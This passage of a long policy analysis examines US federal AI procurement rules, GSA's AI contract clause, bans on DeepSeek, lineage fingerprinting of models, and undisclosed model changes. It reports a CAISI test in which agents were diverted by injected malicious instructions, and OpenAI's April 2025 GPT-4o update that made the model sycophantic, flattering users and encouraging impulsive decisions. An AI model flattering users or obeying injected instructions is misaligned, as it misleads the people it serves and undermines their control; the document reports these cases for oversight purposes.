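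An agency soliciting bids for the claims tool would have to request the developer's acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guides for users; and a way to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate the principles. When a model is part of other software, agencies must also ask how the model was developed and operates. But Vought acknowledges that resellers and integrators often have less information than the developer, and that the developer may not cooperate. The reseller of the claims tool could pass on a model card without knowing whether the tool still uses that model.

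If the planned use calls for it, agencies may also ask for system prompts, content filters, bias test results, and any changes the vendor made to another company's model. They can ask whether any training took place outside the United States, and in which country. An honest answer would reveal an American product built on Chinese weights, so an agency with a condition on a model's origin should always ask that question.

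Under the memo, agencies should, where practicable, avoid requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. This protects developers' most valuable property but rules out the most direct way to compare last year's model with today's. An agency could still ask for a fingerprint of the weights file, though the memo doesn't mention this option. The fingerprint would show whether the file had changed without disclosing the weights.

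All these documents describe the model at the time of purchase. Vought, citing M-25-22, says agencies should *consider* requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds AI features or components. If the benefits agency omits that term, it could still have the original model card on file two years after the vendor replaced the model.

### Reports from users and termination

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to create a process for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. Such reporting takes little effort and covers ordinary work. Suppose the claims tool drafts 1,000 letters a day, 1 percent of them contain a false statement, and caseworkers notice and report one error in ten. The agency would get about one report a day. If the vendor replaced the model without notice and the error rate tripled, the agency would get about three, and anyone counting the reports would probably notice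 within two weeks. However, the reports would not reveal a switch to a barred model that wrote equally good letters.

Someone also has to count the reports from caseworkers. A general inbox at the vendor satisfies the memo's requirement for a feedback channel, so if caseworkers write there instead of to their own agency, the vendor will see an increase in reports before the agency does.

The memo tells agencies to describe the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct an identified violation. A vendor that corrects each violation when the agency finds it can therefore keep the contract.

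The word "material" could also help the agency in a False Claims Act suit. The Supreme Court held in *Escobar* that such a label is relevant but does not settle whether a falsehood is material, so continuing to pay the contractor could still weaken the agency's case.

### Whether an agency can test the principles

Parts of truth-seeking are fairly easy to test. The benefits agency can ask the tool for facts the agency already knows, such as the date of a claim, and count the mistakes. It can also give the tool a file with a missing medical report and check whether the tool flags the omission.

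The memo does not set a pass mark. In June 2026, GSA proposed that a model "must be truthful". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that no current model could meet an absolute standard. It preferred "commercially reasonable efforts", but a breach of that standard would be harder to prove than a breach of a fixed error limit.

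Neutrality is harder to test. The memo mentions using pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, an agency could request 200 pairs of letters, each with one letter supporting a bill and one opposing it, and find that the model refuses to write 4 of the supporting letters and 16 of the opposing ones. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, so the agency could conclude that the model treats the two requests differently. But the test would not show whether the developer intended the difference, which is what the memo forbids, or whether the difference amounts to a "dogma".

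The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement called the terms subjective and untestable, and warned that contracting officers would enforce them inconsistently. It asked for objective criteria or an established evaluation framework. Some civil liberties groups worry more about misuse. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation as saying that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She feared that officials could use the phrase to reject a vendor because of views they disliked.

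OMB defends the principles by arguing that agencies need reliable outputs free of harmful ideological bias. Few critics dispute that aim, and McSherry herself called bias a significant problem and said it was hard to object to evaluating models for it. The neutrality principle is also limited in scope, because it allows judgments that the user can readily see. A vendor may therefore comply if it tells caseworkers about a slanted system prompt, but not if it hides the prompt. An agency that obtains the prompt can check this by reading it, which takes much less argument than deciding whether a paragraph is neutral.

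An agency can detect a change without defining neutrality. If the gap between the two kinds of letter grows from 2 percentage points to 6 in a month on the same questions, the agency has good reason to ask the vendor what changed.

Truthfulness matters much more than politics for the claims tool. A footnote in the memo makes a similar point about a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

### Three versions of GSA's clause

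GSA put its rules into a single clause, 552.239-7001, and released the first draft on March 6, 2026, as part of an update to its schedules. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA then postponed the clause and extended the comment period to April 3.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was the strictest on origin. It allowed only "American AI Systems", a term from M-25-22, and prohibited any component that a non-US entity made, developed or controlled. It also required a license for "any lawful Government purpose", days after the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing a similar term. Contractors had 30 days from award to name every AI system they used.

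The March draft would have let an agency and a contractor agree to revise its paragraph on model changes when they signed an individual order. A vendor with a popular product might therefore have persuaded an agency to give up notice of changes, although it could not have negotiated away the government's right to test.

GSA published a second draft on June 17 and took comments until August 3 (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, this version limited the license to the purposes in the contract and replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize the use of" LLMs that met certain criteria. Under the criteria listed in Holland & Knight (2026), a US-incorporated company had to develop, manage and operate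 the model, no foreign government could compel disclosure of government data, and companies under the influence of adversary governments could not develop or operate the core parts.

The ban in the March draft would have been hard to comply with, since an AI product may contain open-source code from many countries. But the duty in the June draft would be hard to enforce. If the claims vendor used a Chinese model for one request in five, an agency could object under the March draft as soon as it found out, while under the June draft it would have to show that the vendor could have used American models more.

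GSA issued the clause that was in force at the end of September as a class deviation, a change that applies to a whole category of contracts before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | In force from October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Contracts for AI capabilities | An LLM processes government data, with exceptions | An LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
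| Foreign AI | Prohibited, including components | "Maximize the use of" models under US control | Origin and foreign-control rules, which need not flow down for some open components |
| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | The model "must be truthful" | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually |
| Suppliers covered | Every service provider | Four defined roles | Subcontractors that handle government data |
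| Notice of a breach | No general deadline | 72 hours, for any known breach | 72 hours, for a material breach |
| Suspension of use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

### What contractors said they could not do

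GSA received more than 75 comments that summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections. One objection was that the rule might exclude open-source AI. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

Many objections concerned the prime contractor, which often knows little about the model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said that a contractor using another company's model often won't know about a change unless the developer publishes release notes. It added that the large developers sell on standard terms, do not accept customers' flowdown clauses, and do not sign attestations for individual contracts. Contractors have an interest in saying this because they want less liability, but it fits the claims-tool example, in which the integrator has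 no agreement with the developer. If the association is right, requiring prime contractors to report model changes will often produce no reports, even from honest companies.

One of the remedies the association offered was to let contractors rely on existing documents, such as security certifications and FedRAMP packages. This would save work, but those documents concern security and would seldom show which model answered a caseworker. A better suggestion was for GSA to negotiate terms with the main developers and publish a list of those it had accepted. GSA has far more bargaining power than a small integrator and could ask developers to notify it directly when they change a model. GSA would still need another way to learn whether the claims vendor was using the promised model.

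The association also said an integrator *can* document how it configured the prompts, how it checked the retrieval system, and what it found when it sampled outputs. An agency that asked for the prompt history and the samples could detect some silent swaps without the developer's help.

Most of the complaints about cost concerned staff time. Under the June draft, contractors had to disclose all LLMs "used or made available" in performing the contract. The association feared that a large company would have to list every AI tool its employees could open, and that contracting officers would have to read lists full of irrelevant products. It also objected to logging each employee's use of an AI tool and to reporting trivial breaches within 72 hours. PSC asked for a phased timeline and a lighter compliance burden.

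GSA accepted much of this. It excluded contractors' internal use of AI, limited the 72-hour rule to material breaches, capped removal costs and dropped the four supplier roles. Nvidia had argued that obligations should depend on the data rather than on who made the model, and GSA largely took that approach. It also removed most references to the "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must still provide documentation about testing for those principles on request, and the executive order still requires agencies to buy models that follow them.

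Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, told Will that the changes reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but thought parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

### Notice of a change for the worse

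The contractor must notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioral limits, or makes outputs less accurate. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that the notice must explain the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and what negative effects the contractor found. The duty applies even if the model keeps its name, so it could cover a compressed model or an edited system prompt, which might not require notice under FedRAMP.

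But the deadline starts when the contractor identifies the change. If the claims vendor compresses its model in January and first measures the effect on April 10, a notice on April 17 is on time. A vendor that never measures the effect may never have anything to report. The clause therefore gives contractors a reason not to test for changes, much as the reasonable inquiry under Section 889 does. An agency could reduce the problem by requiring the vendor to run a fixed set of tests every month and report the results.

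The seven-day rule also does not cover changes that maintain or improve quality. If the vendor switched to a Chinese model that writes better letters, this rule would not require it to tell the agency. The June draft would have required 30 days' notice before a contractor added, replaced or materially changed any model, or changed the developer or host. Zava's account of the clause in force does not mention this requirement. If GSA dropped it, the agency lost the provision that most directly addressed undisclosed changes of supplier.

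### Access to the next model

Before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side. The minimum period is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The benefits agency could run 500 past claims through both versions and compare the errors before any claimant received a letter from the new model.

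"Reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access, as Zava points out. The word "replacing" is also open to argument. A vendor could keep the old model but send 90 percent of requests to a cheaper one. It would not have discontinued anything, so it could claim that it had only changed its routing. The agency would then get no comparison period, even though caseworkers would rarely see an answer from the model they tested.

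The contractor has a lighter duty when another company controls a model's retirement. The contractor must pass on that company's notice within five business days of receiving it and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. Zava gives the recent example of Anthropic, which announced on September 30, 2026, that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, giving customers 61 days' notice.

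A long supply chain uses up part of that time. If the host, the vendor and the integrator each waited five business days before passing on the notice, the agency would lose three weeks and have about 40 days left, which is still enough for a 30-day comparison. If the developer gave only 30 days' notice, the agency would have nine days left. Public announcements help because anyone at the agency who knows the model's name can read the developer's retirement page.

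### Testing the product that caseworkers use

The government's right to test has remained since the March draft. Besides bias, truthfulness and safety, the tests may cover "unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", as quoted by Will. "Other factors" is broad enough to include whether the model has changed.

The agency may test the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for government users. A developer's public test service could run a different version of the model, without the claims vendor's system prompt, filters or routing. A test through the caseworkers' interface covers all of these, whichever company controls them. Unlike most of the clause's other protections, it doesn't depend on a contractor noticing or admitting a change.

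Contractors need only make best efforts to provide the tools for such tests, though in March GSA had written that they "must" provide them. Zava recommends that buyers try these tests during a pilot. The pilot would also be a good time for the benefits agency to record its baseline, because the vendor still wants the contract then.

GSA's clause gives agencies the right to test but does not specify how often. Someone has to write the questions, check the answers and keep both for years, so a small agency might never test at all. GSA could run a shared testing service for products that many agencies buy, although each agency's configuration would still need some separate tests.

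Agencies have had little time to use the right. The clause became mandatory less than seven weeks before early December, and GSA had planned to add it to the schedules in a November 6 update. An agency that started at once would have, at most, a baseline and one or two later rounds to compare with it.

### Records of routing and promises from suppliers

For products that take intermediate steps before answering, the contractor must provide a summary of those steps. According to Zava, the summary includes which model each request went to, what sources the system retrieved and whether any human reviewer had access. The agency can retrieve the summary through a documented interface. If the claims vendor secretly began sending easy claims to a cheaper model, an accurate summary would show when the vendor started and how many requests it had redirected.

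But the contractor must provide these details only for steps the system performs *and records*. In March, GSA had called for routing decisions "with accompanying rationale" as a minimum. Now a vendor that does not log its routing may have no such details to provide. If a required capability doesn't exist at award, the contractor can promise best efforts to develop it and offer an interim solution. An agency should ask for a sample record before signing, because it will have less leverage afterward.

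The contractor must also report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours. This helps when an honest integrator discovers that its vendor used a barred model, but it depends on the contractor finding the violation and judging it material. A vendor whose product works well may consider a breach of the origin condition immaterial, so the agency's contract should state that such a breach is material.

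According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors can now use documented due diligence to help demonstrate compliance, whereas the June draft listed only flowdown and attestations. This partly addresses the complaint that developers refuse to sign anything, because a contractor can keep a record of what it asked and how it checked. But if a developer never answers the contractor's emails, the agency can see from the record that the contractor tried but not which model is running.

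### Products and suppliers outside the clause

The clause covers chatbots, agents, AI-enabled document tools and other products if the LLM is a material feature and handles government data. It does not apply when only the contractor's internal systems use an LLM, or when the government neither requires the product's LLM functions, nor has access to them, nor uses them to process its data. The claims tool is clearly covered. If the agency instead hired consultants who summarized the claims on their own systems, the clause would normally not apply, even if they used a barred model and delivered only the finished text, unless the contracting officer had specified otherwise. Other terms on data protection might still apply.

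Because this exclusion is automatic, if a vendor adds an LLM to ordinary software in an update and the clause is already in the contract, nobody needs to amend it. But the vendor is usually the first to know that the clause has begun to apply, and an agency that doesn't know about the new feature has no reason to ask for disclosures about it.

Older contracts may also lack these protections. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) lets contracting officers decide whether to add such changes to contracts already signed. GSA's rules require "appropriate consideration" for these additions, meaning each side has to get something in return. If the benefits agency signed its three-year contract in early 2026, it might have to pay for the right to test or wait for the renewal. The deviation also applies only to GSA's own contracting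 offices. Agencies that order through GSA's contracts benefit from it, but an agency that negotiates its own contract would have to write similar terms itself.

An exception lets prime contractors avoid passing the rules on origin and foreign control down to suppliers for two kinds of open technology. One is the fully open model, whose developer publishes the architecture, weights, code and data. The other is the open-LLM component, which is free, openly licensed software available as source code. The exception does not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but not the training code and data. Most of the well-known Chinese models are open-weight, so the origin rules should still flow down to a subcontractor that runs one on government data.

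GSA's definition of an open component refers to source code, so it probably doesn't cover a freely licensed weights file, which contains numbers produced by a training program. A vendor might still argue that it does. An agency can avoid the dispute by writing its condition on origin into the order and naming derivative models in that condition.

When a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and anything it developed specially for the government, including fine-tuned weights, caches and backups, and document the deletion in writing. This protects claimants' medical information, but it may also destroy evidence of which model wrote their letters, years before the deadline for a suit under the False Claims Act. The clause lets the government direct otherwise in writing, so an agency that suspects a silent swap should order the contractor, before the contract ends,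 to keep the relevant records.

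## Products built on another company's model

A condition that covers derivative models is useful only if somebody can find out which model a vendor started from. When the American company Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, it didn't mention that the model was derived from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An outsider identified the base model within hours.

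### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), Cursor attributed the model's better scores to its "first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on large amounts of text, so a careful reader could have guessed that there was an earlier model, which the post doesn't name.

A developer who posts online as Fynn passed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that can display what an application sends over the internet. One request contained the model's internal name, which began with "kimi-k2p5". According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor quickly fixed the oversight. By then Fynn's post about the discovery was spreading, and it eventually had 2.6 million views.

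A Cursor vice president, Lee Robinson, confirmed the connection within hours. He said that about a quarter of the computing power used for Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission a mistake. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to Kimi through an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. Later documents name the base model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the company chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing candidate models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming, and how efficiently they ran.

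Kimi K2.5's license also required disclosure from large companies. According to the license text quoted by Tepix, a forum user, a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its interface. The condition covers derivative works, so it still applies after further training. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor might not have met it at first. Moonshot did not complain publicly, and the partnership may have had its own terms.

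Moonshot has since tightened its license. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that the license for Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, adds a condition for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. A purchasing authority could ask to see that agreement.

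Fynn's method would not work on the benefits agency's claims tool. Cursor runs on the user's computer and sent the model's name in a request that a proxy there could read. In the claims tool, the vendor's server sends the name to the cloud host, so a proxy on a caseworker's computer would not capture it. Cursor could also have used a different internal name. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote. The quick discovery is therefore little evidence of how many other products are built on undisclosed base models.

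There may be many such products. VentureBeat argues that in March 2026 few Western open-weight models were powerful enough for this kind of product. Google's largest Gemma 3 model had 27 billion parameters, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had about a trillion, though it used only 32 billion at a time. OpenAI's larger open-weight model used 5.1 billion at a time, and Meta had indefinitely delayed its biggest Llama 4 model. A vendor could choose a Chinese base model for ordinary engineering reasons and leave it out of the announcement because some customers would object.

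### The bans on DeepSeek

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, might not have stopped a defense contractor from writing code with Composer 2. Section 1532 requires the Defense Department to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems and devices, and bars contractors from using such AI to perform a defense contract. Both rules had to be in place within 30 days.

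The definition, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek" but does not use the word "derivative". It also covers AI from High Flyer, the investment firm that funded DeepSeek, and from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it has at least a 20 percent stake.

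For other Chinese developers, the Secretary of Defense only has to *consider* issuing guidance that excludes their models. A developer qualifies if it is based in China or another "covered nation", appears on certain US government lists, or is under foreign control that the Department considers unmitigated. Moonshot qualifies because it is Chinese, but section 1532 requires contractors to avoid Kimi only if the Secretary issues guidance that covers it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* summarizes the section more broadly, as an outright prohibition on AI systems from covered nations. A contracting officer who relied on that summary would conclude that the law already barred Kimi.

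Section 1532 gives contractors little guidance on how to check for prohibited AI. Unlike Section 889, which covers telecom equipment, it does not require an attestation, define a reasonable inquiry or mention subcontractors. Freshfields, a law firm, advises that contractors will have to investigate where an AI system came from and who owns its developer. The Secretary can waive the prohibitions case by case for research, testing, military operations or mission-critical functions.

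Section 6604 of the same act covers national security systems that intelligence agencies or their contractors operate. It is narrower and applies to "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*.

Most state and foreign bans also began with the app. In early 2025, Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state-issued devices, and New York banned it from the devices and networks that its technology office manages. Australia ordered its federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services. This order is broader because downloaded weights could count as a product.

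The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it considers linked to China's military. The list reached 188 companies in June 2026 and includes Baidu and Alibaba, which develops the open-weight Qwen models. According to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026), the Pentagon can no longer contract directly with these companies. Alibaba denies any military ties. A ban on direct contracts does not affect an American vendor that sells a derivative of Qwen.

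Congress could revise the wording in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. By mid-October 2026, the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The act is a natural place for a correction because it is one of the few bills Congress passes every year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) make the same point about AI legislation generally in *The NDAA*.

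### Four ways to use DeepSeek's work

Suppose four vendors offer the benefits agency a claims tool. The first sends each claim to DeepSeek's online service, and the second runs DeepSeek's weights on servers in Virginia. The third downloads the weights and trains them further on old claims. The fourth starts with an American model and trains it on answers generated by DeepSeek's model, a process called distillation. Section 1532 covers only defense work and section 6604 only intelligence systems, so the table is based on the assumption that each vendor also sells its product to defense and intelligence agencies. Its entries are inferences from the wording of the rules.

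| Product | Section 1532 | Section 6604 | State bans on the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's online service | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| DeepSeek's weights on American servers | Covered | Doubtful | Probably not covered |
| Weights that an American vendor trained further | Unclear | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| American model trained on DeepSeek's answers | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

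Whether the third product is covered depends on the meaning of "successor". The word usually describes a later version that replaces an earlier one, such as DeepSeek's V4 after its V3. On that reading, an American vendor's version is not a successor, and DeepSeek did not develop it. The Department could answer that the weights still contain artificial intelligence developed by DeepSeek, whatever the vendor added. That argument is strong if the vendor trained the model only briefly, but weaker if the vendor supplied three quarters of the computing power, as Cursor did with Kimi. Moonshot's license avoids the problem by including "any derivative works", and Congress could have used similar wording.

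In January 2025 DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama models that it had distilled from its own R1 model by training them on R1's answers. Section 1532 covers them because DeepSeek did the training, even though the weights came from an American company. If an American vendor trained the same Llama model on the same answers, the product would behave in much the same way but would probably be lawful.

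Governments have given several reasons for banning DeepSeek, and these apply to the four products differently. The concern that Chinese authorities could read claimants' medical files applies only to the first product, since the other vendors can keep the files on American machines. A network rule on where the data may go would address that concern better than a ban on weights. Concerns about security weaknesses or politically slanted behavior apply to the second product as much as the first, because those traits are in the weights. Further training may or may not weaken them.

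The best public evidence on such traits comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that DeepSeek's lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In one security test, CAISI gave agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on the American models. Hosting the model in Virginia would not protect a claims tool from such an instruction, which could be in a letter that a claimant uploads.

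A model's political behavior can depend on the language it is used in. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier relative of the model behind Composer 2, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An agency that tested it only in English could therefore miss most of the censorship. This may hardly matter for letters about disability benefits, but it would matter a good deal for a tool that summarizes Chinese news for diplomats. Vendors can also try to remove the censorship with further training, as the American company Perplexity did with R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it released in February 2025. Perplexity was open about the model's origin.

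Users might not be able to tell from the quality of the work that a product runs on a Chinese model. In tests from April 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. That gap would matter for difficult research, but summarizing a claim file does not require the newest model.

An agency that wants to ban derivatives could define them by training history, for example as "any model whose training began from weights developed by a listed company". That wording covers the second and third products. A ban that also covered the fourth would be hard to enforce, because text written by popular models is now all over the internet, and a developer may train on some of it without knowing.

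### Comparing weights

If the agency can obtain a product's weights, it has a fairly good chance of finding out what they came from. Training from scratch starts with random numbers, so two companies that train separately end up with different weights even if their models give similar answers. A company that builds on Kimi starts with Kimi's weights, and traces of them usually remain after further training.

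*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) describes a simple way to look for these traces. Each layer of a language model contains four large tables of numbers, called the query, key, value and output matrices, which help determine how the words in a text affect one another. The method calculates the standard deviation of each table, a measure of how widely its numbers are spread:

σ = std(*M*), for each matrix *M* in each layer.

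A model with 40 layers gives four sequences of 40 values. The method rescales each sequence so that a difference in overall magnitude alone does not make two models look different, then compares the patterns. The paper's hypothesis is that the pattern from one layer to the next is characteristic of a model's ancestry.

A newer test also tries to tell descendants from distilled models. The standard design of these networks gives even unrelated models some common structure, so Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, remove that structure before comparing the rest. On their benchmarks, every descendant scored higher than every independent or distilled model (an AUROC of 1.0, the highest possible), including descendants that had been compressed or trained further. In a case study of ten public models, the test correctly identified three as related to Llama 2 and seven as unrelated.

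The test scored perfectly on these benchmarks but may be less accurate on a product like Composer 2. The benchmarks used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and an even simpler type of network. The test also needs two models with compatible structures. Cursor used about three times as much computing power on its own training as had gone into the base model, and it is unclear how well the base model's traces would survive that much additional training.

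Identifying a model's base now takes less data than it used to. *modelDNA* (2026) presents a tool that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights, whereas a full download of a model with seven billion parameters would take about 15 gigabytes. The tool compares the sample with a database of known base models and gives one of eight verdicts with a probability, or gives no verdict if the evidence is weak. It can also estimate the proportions of each model in a merged one. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that some earlier tests only check a suspect model against one designated source, so an investigator has to guess the source first.

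Getting the weights is harder. OMB has told agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to hand them over, but an independent assessor could run the comparison on the vendor's servers and report only the result. The assessor would also need to confirm that the weights it tested are the ones used in the system that caseworkers use.

### Comparing answers

Without the weights, the agency has to rely on what the model writes. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) covers investigators who have full access to a base model but can only send requests to the suspect one. The investigator extracts a fingerprint from the base model's behavior, then checks whether the suspect model has kept it. This suits an agency that suspects Kimi or DeepSeek, because it can download and study the base model, but not one trying to identify Claude inside a product, since Anthropic keeps Claude's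 weights private.

*TokenPrint* (2026) instead compares models by their output patterns, using 250 short runs of each. It works even if the models share no weights, so it might detect that one model learned from another's answers. For the same reason, it is less useful as proof that one model descends from another. If the fourth vendor's distilled model resembles DeepSeek, a comparison of answers might flag it, while Thakur and Khoury's test should class it as unrelated. Both results could be correct, so the contract would have to specify which kind of relationship it prohibits. *TokenPrint* recommends using its comparisons to generate leads for closer investigation.

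A finished product is also harder to test than a bare model. The vendor's system prompt and filters change the answers, and the tool may refuse any question that isn't about a claim. Some tests need the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, but most products show only the text.

False alarms would be common here too, as they were in GSA's keyword searches. Suppose an agency tests 500 products, of which 10 contain a barred derivative. The test finds 9 of the 10 and has a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, so it also flags about 10 of the 490 compliant products. Roughly half of the flagged vendors would have done nothing wrong, so excluding every flagged vendor would be unfair and probably lead to lawsuits. But the agency could reasonably request training records from the 19 or so vendors and ask what they had built on, a question Cursor answered within hours once somebody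 had evidence.

### Bills of materials for AI

It would be simpler if vendors listed their base models from the start. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is the counterpart of the hardware lists the FCC mentioned. A basic SBOM identifies each component's supplier, name and version, and shows how the components depend on one another. An SBOM for AI adds details about elements such as models and datasets.

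Two new sets of government guidance cover these lists. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum elements of a list for AI systems, which experts from the member governments had been developing since August 2025. The elements are voluntary but may help companies comply with parts of the EU's AI Act, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). In July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from other countries updated the minimum elements for software in general. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) explains that the update applies to AI software and to software that customers use over the internet, and that buyers should request these lists. The claims tool is covered because customers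 use it over the internet.

A vendor can still write an accurate list that hides the base model. For Composer 2, the entry "model: Composer 2; supplier: Cursor" would be true, but it omits the base model, Kimi. To learn about Kimi, a buyer would have to require the vendor to name the parent model, that model's parent, and so on back to the first. A fingerprint of the weights file can identify an exact copy of Kimi, but not a model derived from it.

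An honest vendor may not know every model its product descends from. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, has an optional field for a model's parent and does not check what uploaders enter. More than 60 percent of the models there document no parentage, according to *modelDNA*. A vendor that builds on a model from the site can pass on only what the uploader wrote.

Because the guidance is voluntary, no agency has to check the lists. An independent assessor could compare a list with the vendor's cloud bills and, if it has access to the weights, run a lineage test. The list would make that test easier because the assessor would only have to check whether the model descends from the named parent. The vendor would also need to date the list and issue a new version after every model change.

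### The end of the software attestation mandate

After attackers broke into federal agencies in 2020 through software from the company SolarWinds, OMB required agencies to obtain a signed form from software producers before using certain software. On the form, which CISA wrote, producers attested that they followed secure development practices. OMB withdrew this broad requirement on January 23, 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026).

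OMB called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it favored compliance over real investment in security, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*. OMB also said the form diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own software and did not address insecure hardware. Agencies may still ask for the form or an SBOM.

The withdrawal is a warning against requiring every AI vendor to fill in a new form. Vendors pay the cost immediately, but the benefit is hard to demonstrate because nobody can count the break-ins that a form prevented. The withdrawal is weaker evidence against component lists. The old form covered a company's general practices, which a buyer can hardly check from outside. "This model descends from Llama" is a specific claim that a lineage test or an invoice can disprove, and a vendor that made it falsely would have trouble explaining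 it as a difference of opinion.

Leaving the choice to each agency could also create more work for contractors. During the removal of Claude, contractors received forms with different wording and deadlines, and the same could happen if 20 agencies each wrote their own questions about base models. A shared form with a few specific fields would be easier to answer.

OMB still requires agencies to maintain complete inventories of their software and hardware, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). If the benefits agency added a field for each product's base model, it could search its own records after a new ban instead of writing to every vendor. It would still have to ask the vendors whose entries were blank or out of date.

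## Behavior changes under an unchanged model name

An agency can list the base model of every product it buys and still not know how those products currently behave. Developers retrain and reconfigure models without renaming them, and sometimes break them by accident. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all published accounts of changes that went wrong. The accounts identify who noticed each change, and their dates show roughly how long it had lasted by then.

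### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o during its first year in ChatGPT without changing the model's name. An update in April 2025 made the model sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to training. OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones that score well. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the ratings, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

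OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It watched usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours, and on Tuesday it confirmed the withdrawal in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI does not date the first complaint, but it discovered the problem within three days of starting the release.

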